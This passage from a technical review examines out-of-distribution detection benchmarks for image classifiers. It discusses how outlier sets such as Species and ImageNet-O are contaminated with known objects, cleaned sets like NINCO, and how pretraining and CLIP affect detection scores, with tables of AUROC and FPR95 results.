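| Places365 | 365 | 76.0% | 85.8% | 9.8 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 84.6% | 87.2% | 2.6 |
| ImageNet-21K-P (TResNet-M) | 11,221 | 54.6% | 63.2% | 8.6 |

The gap is much larger in all three large settings than on CIFAR-10, but it does not grow steadily with the number of classes. Artificial outliers also account for much of the Places365 figure. MaxLogit raises the AUROC from 72% to 98% on computer-generated blobs, but only from 61% to 64% on photographs of 69 kinds of scene not in Places365, the closest outliers in that test. The Species result is better evidence for MaxLogit in this respect, since all of its outliers are photographs.

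There is also evidence that MSP gets worse as classes are added. Yang, Gebhardt and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and Li in which the FPR95 of MSP rose from 17.3% with 50 classes to 76.9% with 1,000. To address this, Huang and Li divide the classes into groups of related ones and train with a softmax inside each group. Yang, Gebhardt and colleagues used the same grouping for a new anomaly score, which averaged 84.2% with the grouping and 78.4% with an ordinary softmax.

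More recent results for ImageNet-1K are mixed. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 photographs from ImageNet-1K's validation set that annotators judged to show none of its 1,000 classes. They tested eight networks on these outliers. MaxLogit's AUROC was higher than MSP's with three of the networks, the same with ResNet-50, and up to 2.4 points lower with the other four. But its FPR95 was 2.7 to 8.6 points better with every network except ResNet-50.

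These two findings are compatible because the least confident ID images determine the threshold for FPR95. If many of those images are ordinary pictures with several look-alike classes, MaxLogit would help most near that threshold, even if it ranks the remaining images no better than MSP.

### Species with ImageNet-1K classifiers

Most later papers that use Species pair it with ImageNet-1K rather than ImageNet-22K. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet-1K objects in 57.0% of the Species images they could judge (see the next section), even though a species with no class in ImageNet-22K should also have none in its subset ImageNet-1K.

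Species results for networks trained on ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-22K are not comparable. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested their eight ImageNet-1K classifiers on 10,000 Species images, and the best AUROC for each network ranged from 79.9% to 88.5%. The highest mean AUROC in the original ImageNet-22K experiment was 63.2%. The newer figures come from different networks with far fewer classes, and each is the best result from 21 anomaly scores, selected by performance on the test outliers. Readers need to know which classes a network learned to judge whether an AUROC of 80% on Species is good.

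Averaging results can make it even harder to see which datasets were paired. Yang, Gebhardt and colleagues test an ImageNet-1K classifier on each of the ten groups of Species as a separate outlier set, with at most 12,800 images per group. They add four sets of textures, scenes and plants. Species therefore supplies ten of the fourteen numbers in their overall mean, and the microorganisms, with 1,408 images, count as much as the fungi.

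Little work from 2025 or 2026 seems to test ImageNet-22K classifiers on Species, so the evidence for this pairing still comes from three networks and two anomaly scores. One likely reason for the shortage of newer tests is that researchers now use ImageNet-22K mainly for pretraining. Five of the eight networks that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested were trained on ImageNet-22K labels and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, which replaced their ImageNet-22K classes with the smaller ImageNet-1K set.

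*Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) uses ImageNet-22K as an outlier set, rather than as in-distribution data, for networks trained on ImageNet-1K or PASCAL VOC, with overlapping classes removed.

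## Known objects inside the outlier sets

An outlier set is a poor test if its images show objects that the classifier has learned. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured how often this happens in the outlier sets that researchers pair with ImageNet-1K. They drew 400 random images from each set and searched them by eye for objects from the 1,000 classes. They counted an image as in-distribution (ID) if it showed such an object anywhere, even in the background. They ignored images they could not decide on, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

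| Outlier set | Source of the images | Images showing an ImageNet-1K object |
|---|---|---|
| Places (50 kinds of scene) | Places365 | 59.5% |
| Species | iNaturalist | 57.0% |
| SSB-Easy | ImageNet-22K | 53.4% |
| SSB-Hard | ImageNet-22K | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-22K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-22K | 32.1% |
| Textures | Texture photographs | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-22K | 20.2% |
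| OpenImage-O | Open Images | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants (110 species) | iNaturalist | 2.5% |

With 400 images per set, the sampling error is about ±4 points for ImageNet-O and ±5 points for Species, small compared with the differences in the table.

Species and the plant set both come from iNaturalist, but one has more than twenty times the contamination of the other, so the choice of classes matters more than the website. ImageNet-O has the lowest contamination of the five sets drawn from ImageNet-22K, even though its filter tends to keep images of known objects. Manual selection afterwards probably removed many of them.

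The 20.2% figure applies to tests that use all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes as in-distribution. The original ImageNet-O test used only 200 of them, so the share of images that contain an in-distribution object may be lower there.

### Overlapping definitions and stray objects

Some of the contamination occurs because the outlier class itself falls under a training class. ImageNet-O contains pickles, which fall under the ImageNet-1K class "cucumber", and analytical balances, which fall under "scale". Fungi are the largest group in Species, with 23% of its images, and Bitterwolf and colleagues report that they largely coincide with the ImageNet-1K class "mushroom".

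In the remaining cases, the outlier class is new, but the picture incidentally contains a known object, such as a plate in a picture of a table knife or an aeroplane in a picture labelled "sky". A texture labelled "striped" may be the coat of a zebra. Comparing class names cannot reveal these cases.

Categorical overlap is common in sets drawn from ImageNet-22K because of the WordNet hierarchy. Researchers delete the ImageNet-1K synsets and take outliers from what remains. No ImageNet-1K class is a broader term for another, but ImageNet-22K also has broader and narrower classes than those in ImageNet-1K. Deleting "lorikeet" and "vulture" leaves the narrower classes "rainbow lorikeet" and "king vulture". Deleting "golden retriever" leaves the broader class "animal", which may contain pictures of golden retrievers.

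Also deleting every broader and narrower term would solve these cases, but some overlaps would remain because WordNet does not record them all. The class "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class in the hierarchy, yet most of its pictures show German shepherds. "Alley cat" has the same problem with the cat classes.

The words in a synset can also differ in what they cover. ImageNet-1K's orangutan class lists both "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*, the scientific name of only the Bornean species. ImageNet's creators searched the web for each word separately, so the training images may include Sumatran orangutans. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore do not accept a Sumatran orangutan as out-of-distribution (OOD), and they left such unclear cases out of their counts.

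They conclude that a clean and difficult outlier set requires a person to check every image. A program could do this only if it already detected outliers well enough to solve the benchmark.

### The effect on AUROC and FPR95

Let p be the share of the outlier set that shows known objects, and suppose that a detector scores those images like ordinary ID images. If it has an AUROC of A and an FPR95 of F on the clean outliers, the benchmark will report

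$$\text{AUROC} = (1-p)\,A + \frac{p}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{FPR95} = (1-p)\,F + 0.95\,p$$

The term p/2 appears because two images that score alike are in the right order half the time, and the term 0.95p appears because the threshold accepts 95% of images that score like ID images. A perfect detector has A = 1 and F = 0, so its AUROC is 1 − p/2 and its FPR95 is 0.95p.

| Outlier set | AUROC of a perfect detector | FPR95 of a perfect detector |
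|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 98.8% | 2.4% |
| OpenImage-O | 97.6% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 89.9% | 19.2% |
| Species | 71.5% | 54.2% |

Contamination also shrinks the differences between detectors, because both formulas multiply the clean result by 1 − p. A 10-point gap on clean outliers becomes 8 points on ImageNet-O and 4.3 points on Species.

Solving the first formula for A gives a rough correction. CLIP with the LogitGap score has an AUROC of 81.3% on ImageNet-O, which corresponds to about 89% on the clean images. The correction assumes that known objects score like ID images, and there are reasons to doubt this.

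Fungi were among the better-detected Species groups in the results of Hendrycks and colleagues, with an AUROC of 76.8% for TResNet-M with MaxLogit. If the classifier had labelled nearly all of them as mushrooms and scored them like ID images, the AUROC would have been close to 50%. Many fungi are crusts, brackets or jellies that look little like a typical mushroom, which may explain why a network is less confident about them.

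Results for ImageNet-1K classifiers are even harder to reconcile with the assumption. The eight networks tested by Rozumnyi and colleagues scored 79.9% to 88.5% on Species, all above the supposed maximum of 71.5%. If their images are as contaminated as the 400 in the audit, then even with no mistakes on the clean outliers, the best network must have ranked images with known objects as more anomalous than ordinary ID images at least 80% of the time.

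This is plausible because a known object in an outlier set is often small, half hidden or an unusual example of its class, so the network classifies it with lower confidence than it would an object that fills the frame. The figures in the table are therefore estimates for a detector that recognises every known object as easily as it does in ImageNet's own pictures, and real detectors can exceed them.

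### Results after cleaning

Bitterwolf and colleagues also measured the effect directly. They computed the FPR95 of a vision transformer (ViT) on the 400 images from each set, removed the images with known objects, and computed it again. On Species it fell by 25.6 points with MSP and 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score. On Places it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. (The paper gives these reductions as percentages, but they make most sense as points, since it also mentions rates that fell by more than half.)

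The Mahalanobis score gained more than MSP did from cleaning the outlier sets, by 7.6 points on Species and 6.7 on Places, so contamination had made its advantage over MSP look smaller than it was.

These reductions provide another check on the assumption. If a share p of the images is contaminated, removing them lowers FPR95 by p times the difference between the acceptance rates for contaminated and clean images. On Species, that difference must be about 45 percentage points for MSP and 58 for Mahalanobis. On NINCO, an outlier set described below, a ViT accepted 51.9% of clean outliers with MSP and 27.5% with Mahalanobis. If the rates on clean Species images are similar, the ViT accepted about 97% and 86% of the contaminated ones, not far from the assumed 95%.

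The assumption thus seems to work better for FPR95 than for AUROC. The two findings are compatible because the FPR95 threshold is lenient enough that an image with a small known object can be accepted as ID and still score as more anomalous than most ID images.

When outlier sets are contaminated, the benchmark can even count a weaker network's wrong guess as a success. One photograph in the audit shows a flying fox, a large bat, with oranges in the background. The ViT recognised the oranges confidently enough to accept the image, which the benchmark counted as an error. ResNet-50 mistook the bat for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was below the threshold, so it flagged the image and the benchmark counted a success. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that more than 85% of one strong detector's supposed errors on Species were images with known objects.

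### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. Of these classes, 35 come from Species. They include cacti, cuttlefish and a newt, but no fungi. The others come from food photographs, indoor objects, scenes and new web searches, and only one comes from ImageNet-22K.

WordNet definitions, iNaturalist's taxonomy and Wikipedia were first used to decide whether each candidate class could fall under any ImageNet-1K class. The northern elephant seal was accepted as distinct from "sea lion", for example, partly because elephant seals have no external ears. Every image was then inspected by hand, with a ViT's five most likely classes on the screen as a reminder of what to look for. An image was removed if a known object was even partly visible, if the inspector was unsure, or if the outlier itself was missing, as in photographs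 of animal tracks.

The main measure is the average of the 64 separate FPR95 values, so every class counts equally. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet-22K averaged 27.5% with the Mahalanobis score and 51.9% with MSP. With ResNet-50 the order was reversed, at 85.9% for Mahalanobis and 72.4% for MSP, so the better score depends on the network. (The next section discusses how pretraining affects such results.)

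Acceptance rates vary widely between classes. The same ViT with the Mahalanobis score accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often took for sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it took for bagels, but only 3% of silver-haired bats. Fur seals are hard to tell apart from sea lions, but a ViT trained on ImageNet-22K labels 92% of the fur seals correctly.

The best method for the ViT also changed, from ViM on the older outlier sets to Mahalanobis on NINCO. Removing known objects may have caused this, but NINCO also has different classes, and the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

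NINCO comes with 17 sets of artificial images, such as noise, stripes and plain colours, which any good detector should flag. A detector fails a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images. ViM on the ViT accepted every all-white image and 46% of the grey ones, while MSP accepted none. A faulty or covered camera could produce such images, so a good average on photographs is not enough to show that a detector is safe to use.

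Some researchers have responded to the audit by choosing cleaner sets. *COSTARR* (2025), which proposes a new method for recognising unknown classes, cites the contamination figures and tests on 10,000 iNaturalist plants and 7,600 images from OpenImage-O. This choice avoids most known objects, but more than half of the test images are plants.

### A 2026 audit of ImageNet's own images

Rozumnyi and colleagues object that NINCO's images were not collected through ImageNet's process, so a detector might respond to covariate shift instead of new classes. They took their outliers from ImageNet-1K's validation set, where the earlier ReImageNet project had relabelled all 50,000 images. Its annotators marked 474 images as showing no ImageNet-1K class and another 2,123 as uncertain.

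Two annotators checked each of these images independently, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. For each image, they could consult a description written by a language model, a reverse image search, the original label, and pictures of the most similar ImageNet-1K classes.

| ReImageNet's verdict | Confirmed as OOD | Showed a known object | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet-1K class (474) | 205 | 197 | 72 |
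| Uncertain (2,123) | 450 | 765 | 908 |

Almost 42% of the images that trained people had judged free of ImageNet-1K objects did contain one. These images were unusually difficult, so the error rate does not apply to a random sample from Species, but it suggests that people overlook some known objects when they have to keep 1,000 classes in mind. The shares that Bitterwolf and colleagues found may therefore be too low, and NINCO may still contain a few images with ImageNet-1K objects.

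The 655 confirmed outliers make up 1.3% of the validation set, though nearly every ImageNet test treats that set as purely ID. If a perfect detector scored them all as outliers, its AUROC would drop to 99.3%. Outliers in the validation set therefore matter much less than the contamination of Species or ImageNet-O.

For one large network, the best FPR95 on these 655 images was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO. NINCO's different sources may explain part of this gap. The choice of classes may also contribute, because more than half of the 655 images show close relatives of the class they had been assigned in ImageNet.

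### Species and ImageNet-22K

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked Species for ImageNet-1K objects, although the dataset is meant for ImageNet-22K classifiers. They did not count ImageNet-22K objects, but every ImageNet-1K class is also in ImageNet-22K, so contamination for the larger set should be at least the 57% found for ImageNet-1K.

The inference could fail for the networks in the original experiment, which learned only the classes of ImageNet-21K-P. If that cleaned version dropped some ImageNet-1K classes, the networks would not have learned to recognize objects from those classes. It probably dropped few, because its cutoff was 500 images per class and ImageNet-1K has about 1,280 training images per class on average. Comparing the two class lists would show which classes, if any, it dropped.

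NINCO provides more direct evidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues used a classifier trained on ImageNet-22K to look for ImageNet-22K classes that overlap with each NINCO class. They list a specific overlapping class for at least 25 of the 35 NINCO classes taken from Species. For example, the marbled newt overlaps with "newt", the silver-haired bat with "bat", and the Central American tapir with "tapir". ImageNet-22K has no separate classes for these species, but it has classes for the broader groups they belong to.

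Whether such an animal is an outlier depends on the task. An ecologist who needs the exact species would want the system to flag a marbled newt. But the newt is in-distribution under the rule that Bitterwolf and colleagues applied to the Sumatran orangutan, because "newt" is a correct label for it.

This overlap may also help explain the poor results on animals, since the benchmark penalizes a network for confidently and correctly labeling a newt. But overlap alone would lower the AUROC only to about 50%, so it cannot fully explain MSP's 40.1% for amphibians.

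### Relabelled outlier sets for CIFAR

Yang, Wang and colleagues corrected the outlier sets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), two years before the ImageNet audit. They first identified whole classes that matched a CIFAR class, such as the Chihuahuas in Tiny ImageNet, and then searched the other classes for images that showed CIFAR objects. They kept these images in the test but counted them as in-distribution.

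| Outlier set | Test images | Moved to ID for CIFAR-10 | Moved to ID for CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR dataset | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10,000 | 1,207 | 2,502 |
| LSUN | 10,000 | 2 | 2,429 |
| Places365 | 36,500 | 1,305 | 2,727 |

Almost no LSUN images contain CIFAR-10 objects, but nearly a quarter contain CIFAR-100 objects, presumably because CIFAR-100 has classes for furniture and bridges.

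Yang and colleagues left both CIFAR datasets unchanged. They treated every CIFAR-100 image as an outlier for CIFAR-10, and vice versa, because the classes are disjoint, so their zeros are not the result of a search for stray objects. Such objects are probably rare because of how Krizhevsky's students selected the images, though they may be more common in CIFAR-100's landscape classes.

The next table gives the results for three detectors trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on Tiny ImageNet, before and after the correction. Energy is the score that combines all the logits, and MCD trains two classifiers to disagree on auxiliary outliers.

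| Method | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.46% | 55.0% | 99.8% | 88.8% |
| Energy | 1.56% | 50.6% | 99.5% | 90.4% |
| MCD | 0.01% | 68.6% | 99.9% | 88.9% |

Contamination had made the detectors look better here, whereas it makes them look worse in ImageNet tests. Of the 10,000 Tiny ImageNet images, 1,207 showed CIFAR-10 objects, but before the correction ODIN accepted only 46 images in total. It had therefore rejected at least 96% of the images that showed CIFAR-10 objects. Yang and colleagues conclude that the detectors were responding to small differences between the two data sources rather than to what the images showed.

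The new FPR95 values support this. The corrected test has 11,207 ID images, and the threshold must accept 95% of them, or 10,647. Even if it accepts all 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, it must also accept 647 of the 1,207 moved images, or 54%. A detector that cannot tell Tiny ImageNet's dogs from its other pictures will therefore accept about 54% of the outliers. ODIN accepted 55.0% and Energy 50.6%.

The correction cannot be the only change, however. Even in the worst case, with every moved image ranked as more anomalous than every outlier, AUROC would be about 89.0% for ODIN and 89.1% for MCD, and the reported values are slightly lower. The images may have differed between the two tests. The resizing fault that Tack and colleagues found in ODIN's small ImageNet pictures would also help explain the near-perfect scores before the correction.

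Known objects in the auxiliary outliers used for training can also reduce a classifier's accuracy. Yang and colleagues applied Outlier Exposure to a CIFAR-10 classifier, using Tiny ImageNet's uncorrected training images as the auxiliary set. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.9% to 91.9% because the method trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on every auxiliary image, including those of dogs and cats.

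They then grouped the images by their features. If more than 80% of a group belonged to one CIFAR-10 class, they moved the group's auxiliary images out of the outliers. This filter lowered the average FPR95 over six corrected outlier sets from 50.5% to 40.9% and raised accuracy slightly, to 92.3%.

### Whether a background object makes an image known

The contamination figures for ImageNet depend on the rule that an image is in-distribution (ID) if it shows any object from a training class. This rule can reasonably be disputed, because an ImageNet classifier gives one label per image and people usually take that label to name the main subject. If the classifier answers "orange" for a photo of a flying fox with an orange, someone who wanted to identify the animal gets a confident wrong answer, and for that person the detector should have flagged the image.

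On this view, only categorical overlap spoils an outlier set, so the audit's percentages are upper limits. Bitterwolf and colleagues do not report how much of the contamination in each set is incidental, so the percentages for categorical overlap alone are unknown.

The rule is defensible because a standard classifier isn't trained to identify which object in a new picture the user cares about. ImageNet gives each training image a single label even if the image shows several objects, and "orange" correctly describes part of the flying fox photograph. A benchmark that counts this answer as an error penalises the network for recognising something it was trained to recognise. The stricter rule is therefore fairer for comparing detectors, but it can make a system look safer than it is if the unfamiliar object is the one that matters.

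An image can be anomalous in one region and ordinary everywhere else, as when an unfamiliar object lies on a normal road. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore give each pixel its own anomaly score. For one of their two driving datasets, they removed motorcycles, bicycles and trains from the training images and tested whether a network flagged the pixels showing these objects, which cover 0.83% of an image on average. MaxLogit reached an AUROC of 92.6% and MSP 87.7%.

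Scoring each pixel avoids having to decide whether a whole image is ID or OOD. But it requires outlines of the unfamiliar objects, and the CIFAR, ImageNet-O and Species benchmarks label only whole images.

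## Pretrained models that have already seen the outlier classes

Most image classifiers are now pretrained on a large collection of images to learn general features, then fine-tuned, or trained further, on a smaller dataset for a particular task. A benchmark pair takes its in-distribution classes only from the smaller dataset, so a class can count as an outlier even if pretraining included many labelled pictures of it.

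### Fine-tuned transformers on the CIFAR pair

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K (another name for ImageNet-22K) on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the outliers. Their best network, a vision transformer with a ResNet-50 front end, reached an AUROC of 96%, compared with about 85% for the best earlier result they cite for this pair.

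| Network pretrained on ImageNet-21K | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, 50 layers (convolutional) | 87.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| BiT, 101 layers and three times as wide | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| Mixer-B-16 | 90.4% | 90.2% | 95.3% |
| ViT-B-16 (transformer) | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| ViT-B-16 with a ResNet-50 front end | 91.7% | 92.1% | 96.2% |

With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, MSP on ViT-B-16 scored 97.7%. A ResNet-50 that Liang, Hou and colleagues trained from scratch in 2025 scored 87.2% on the same pair.

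Fort and colleagues also tried the CIFAR-100 task themselves, picking out the CIFAR-10 images from a mixture, and estimated human performance at 96%. They don't claim this is the best a person could do.

They then trained a linear classifier on the network's features, using the 100 ID classes and a few images from each of the ten outlier classes, and used the total probability of the ID classes to separate ID images from outliers. One image per outlier class raised the AUROC to 98.7%, and ten per class raised it to 99.5%. Without the earlier fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, one image per class gave only 88.7%. This setting suits a system whose operators add each outlier they catch to the training data, but it no longer tests whether the network can detect an outlier class without examples of it.

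### The overlap objection

Hendrycks and colleagues object to this result because more than 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes overlap with CIFAR-10. The networks had therefore trained on labelled pictures of dogs, ships and the other "unknown" objects before the test. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 replaces the output classes but does not necessarily erase the features learned for those objects. On Species, which they built to avoid this overlap, the mean AUROC of a ViT-B-16 was at most 62%.

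The gap between 96% and 62% does not measure the effect of the overlap, because the Species test also had about 11,000 ID classes instead of 100 and used no fine-tuning or Mahalanobis score. To isolate the effect, a researcher would have to pretrain the same network with and without the overlapping classes, then run the CIFAR test on both versions.

The table shows that seeing the outlier classes in pretraining is not enough to ensure good detection. All five networks had the same pretraining data, yet the smaller BiT scored below the earlier 85%. The larger BiT classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than the plain ViT-B-16 but was 5 points worse at detection with the Mahalanobis score.

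Fort and colleagues also tested a transformer pretrained without labels, using DINO. They compared it with a transformer trained with labels, which they stopped early so that the two had similar accuracy on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis AUROC was 88.8% without labels and 93.1% with them, and the MSP AUROC was 81.3% without labels and 88.8% with them. Labels in pretraining seem to improve AUROC by 4 to 8 points in this comparison. But pretraining without labels can still expose a network to pictures of the outlier classes, so these results cannot show what would happen if it had never seen them.

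The same paper's experiment on bacterial DNA is better evidence that pretraining can help with unseen classes. The ID classes were ten kinds of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the test outliers were 60 kinds discovered after 2016. Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer on unlabelled sequences that did not include the test outliers. After fine-tuning, its AUROC was 77.5%, compared with 64.8% for a convolutional network without pretraining. The two models also had different architectures, so pretraining may not explain all of the improvement.

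### Familiar and novel outliers

One reply to the overlap objection is that deployed classifiers are pretrained too. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) argue that a classifier on a website will often receive web images like those it was pretrained on. On this view, removing every familiar class from the test would make it less realistic.

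The two sides are concerned with different abilities. Suppose a park's staff build a classifier for ten species of deer from a pretrained network. Most of its outliers will be hikers, dogs and cars. These are familiar outliers, because they were in the pretraining data, and the classifier only has to tell them from its own classes. If the staff also want to discover an undescribed species, the classifier has to detect novel outliers, which appeared in neither stage of training. Fort and colleagues' 96% is evidence about familiar outliers, and Hendrycks and colleagues are right that it does not show how well the networks detect novel ones.

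Outliers from classes seen in pretraining are not always easy to detect. Miyai and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K and trained only a new last layer on CIFAR-100. They then tested how well MSP detected outliers from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet-30, a set of pictures from 30 ImageNet-1K classes.

| Network | Pretraining | AUROC, ImageNet-30 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | With labels | 89.5% | 75.7% |
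| ViT-S | Without labels (iBOT) | 55.5% | 74.4% |
| ViT-S | Without labels (DINO) | 56.6% | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50 | With labels | 80.0% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Without labels (MoCo v2) | 49.2% | 69.2% |

On ImageNet-30, the label-free transformers are more than 30 points worse than the one trained with labels, although iBOT and DINO classify CIFAR-100 slightly better. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how the features are arranged. Training with labels pulls the images of each class into a tight cluster, so an outlier class seen in pretraining stays together, away from the ID classes. Without labels, the images scatter, and some fall among those of an ID class. They recommend comparing pretrained features directly, for example with a nearest-neighbour score, instead of relying on the new classifier's confidence.

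Miyai and colleagues count CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar to these pretrained networks because its images are much smaller than ImageNet's. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as familiar to a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K because the classes overlap. A network may know horses but not blurry 32×32 images of them, so anyone who says a network has "seen" an outlier set should specify whether they mean the objects or the images.

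### How CLIP compares images with names

CLIP makes familiarity harder to avoid, because its training set has 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The model has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and training gives a picture and its own caption similar feature vectors. As *NegRefine* (2025) sets out, a detector then needs only CLIP and the names of the ID classes:

1. Put each class name into a sentence such as "a photo of a wolf", and convert the sentence into a vector tₖ with the text encoder.
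2. Convert the image into a vector v with the image encoder.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between v and each tₖ, which is higher when the vectors point in more similar directions.
4. Apply a softmax to the similarities and take the largest probability.
5. Flag the image if this probability is below a threshold.

The negative of the probability in step 4 is the MCM anomaly score:

$$s_{\text{MCM}}(x) = -\max_k \frac{e^{\cos(v,\,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\cos(v,\,t_j)/\tau}}$$

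The constant τ controls how strongly the softmax magnifies differences in similarity. Suppose the ID classes are wolf, fox and oak, and a picture of a dog has similarities of 0.24, 0.22 and 0.15 to them. With τ = 0.01, "wolf" gets a probability of 88%, and the detector will probably accept the dog as a wolf.

Adding names for outlier classes gives the probability somewhere else to go. Fort and colleagues include them in the softmax and use their total probability as the anomaly score:

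$$s_{\text{names}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{out}} e^{\cos(v,\,t_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{j \in \text{in}} e^{\cos(v,\,t_j)/\tau} + \sum_{j \in \text{out}} e^{\cos(v,\,t_j)/\tau}}$$

If "dog" is also on the list, with a similarity of 0.27, about 95% of the probability goes to that name and 5% to the three ID classes. The next table gives Fort and colleagues' results. For this task, CLIP received only the class names and no images from either dataset.

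| ID set | Outlier set | AUROC, ID names only | AUROC, outlier names added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 93.1% | 99.7% (the one word "number") |

The two CIFAR results with outlier names are identical because the probabilities of the two lists add up to 1, so swapping the datasets only swaps the two sides of the same comparison. With both lists, CLIP sorts pictures between two groups of named classes, neither of which is new to it.

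Operators rarely know the exact names of future outliers, so later methods use substitutes. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes several. NegLabel selects many words from text databases according to their distance from the ID names. EOE prompts a language model for categories that look like each ID class. CLIPN trains an additional text encoder to represent "no", so it can match a picture with the statement that a class is absent.

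Researchers call many of these methods "zero-shot". According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), the term means that the method uses no ID images. The model may still have seen the outlier classes during pretraining.

### Why an unseen class is hard to verify

A researcher can at least read the list of classes in ImageNet-21K, but a web-scale training set has no such list. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) call outlier sets built from unseen categories "empirically unverifiable" for image-text models. The developers of most such models release only the trained weights or nothing at all, so outsiders cannot inspect the training data. Choosing very rare objects does not solve the problem, because they may still appear in that data.

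Even an open training set is difficult to search. A caption may read "our holiday in Peru" over a picture of a tapir, so a text search for "tapir" would miss it. Some captions also mention an animal that the picture does not show. A thorough check would have to search the images too, with a model that can already recognise the object.

Li and colleagues call the problem information leakage and describe two effects. A model may assign a familiar outlier to one of the ID classes, which lowers the model's score. Methods that use text about outliers may recognise the outlier from pretraining rather than infer that it is new, which inflates the score. Because the direction of the bias varies between detectors, researchers cannot correct for leakage by subtracting a fixed number of points.

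CLIP's training data affects detection. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compares models trained on different web collections and finds that the source of the data matters more for detection than its quantity. It does not establish that this is because some collections contain the outlier classes, since the collections may also differ in picture quality and captions.

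### Scores from 2025 and 2026

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are still used to test pretrained models. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* (2025) tests CLIP with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set and CIFAR-10 among the outliers. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses DINOv3, a family of image models pretrained without labels, and finds that larger versions separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 better. The paper shrinks all images to the same resolution before enlarging them, which removes resolution as a cue, but the larger models may still do better because they have learned more about the outlier classes in pretraining.

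*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for ImageNet-1K on OpenOOD's near and far outlier sets. None of the methods in its table trains on ImageNet-1K.

| Method | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | FPR95, near | FPR95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 60.1% | 84.8% | 79.0% | 68.5% |
| NegLabel | 75.2% | 94.9% | 69.5% | 23.7% |
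| AdaNeg with NegLabel | 76.7% | 96.4% | 67.5% | 17.3% |
| The paper's new method | 85.8% | 97.7% | 52.9% | 13.2% |

Adding names helps a great deal on both kinds of outlier, but the best method still accepts more than half of the near outliers at the 95% threshold. MCM's 60.1% is also well below the 76.0% that plain MSP on a ResNet-50 scored on OpenOOD's near sets. *COOkeD* (2025) also finds that CLIP is generally stronger on far outliers, while an ordinary classifier may be stronger on near ones. An audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet-1K objects in about 42% of the images in SSB-Hard, one of the near sets, so some of the errors on near outliers may be correct recognitions.

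Image-only pretraining can do about as well as CLIP on the usual far outliers. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a nearest-neighbour score on DINOv2 averages 92.2% over wildlife, scenes and textures, compared with 93.1% for CLIPN. DINOv2 classifies 86.0% of ImageNet-1K images correctly, compared with 68.5% for CLIPN.

### ImageNet-X and the saturation claim

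Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, say that conventional benchmarks are saturated, with scores too high to separate one method from another. They built a harder test, ImageNet-X, by splitting ImageNet-1K. They grouped its 1,000 classes under 558 WordNet parents, divided the classes under each parent in half, and balanced the result into 500 ID classes and 500 outlier classes, with 25,000 images on each side. For example, the dalmatian is an ID class and the Great Pyrenees is an outlier class.

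Both halves of ImageNet-X went through the same collection process, so it controls for collection differences as a held-out split does, but at a much larger scale. However, the similarity between the halves is uneven because some classes have no sibling in the other half. Two classes for each of the 558 parents would require 1,116 classes, and there are only 1,000, so at least 116 parents have a single class.

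The table gives AUROC for six of the nine CLIP methods that Noda and colleagues tested. The common outliers are iNaturalist, textures and OpenImage-O, and the hard ones are SSB-Hard and NINCO. CoOp and NegPrompt learn from 16 images of each ID class, and the others use none.

| Method | Common outliers | Hard outliers | ImageNet-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5% | 63.7% | 74.3% |
| NegLabel | 94.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% |
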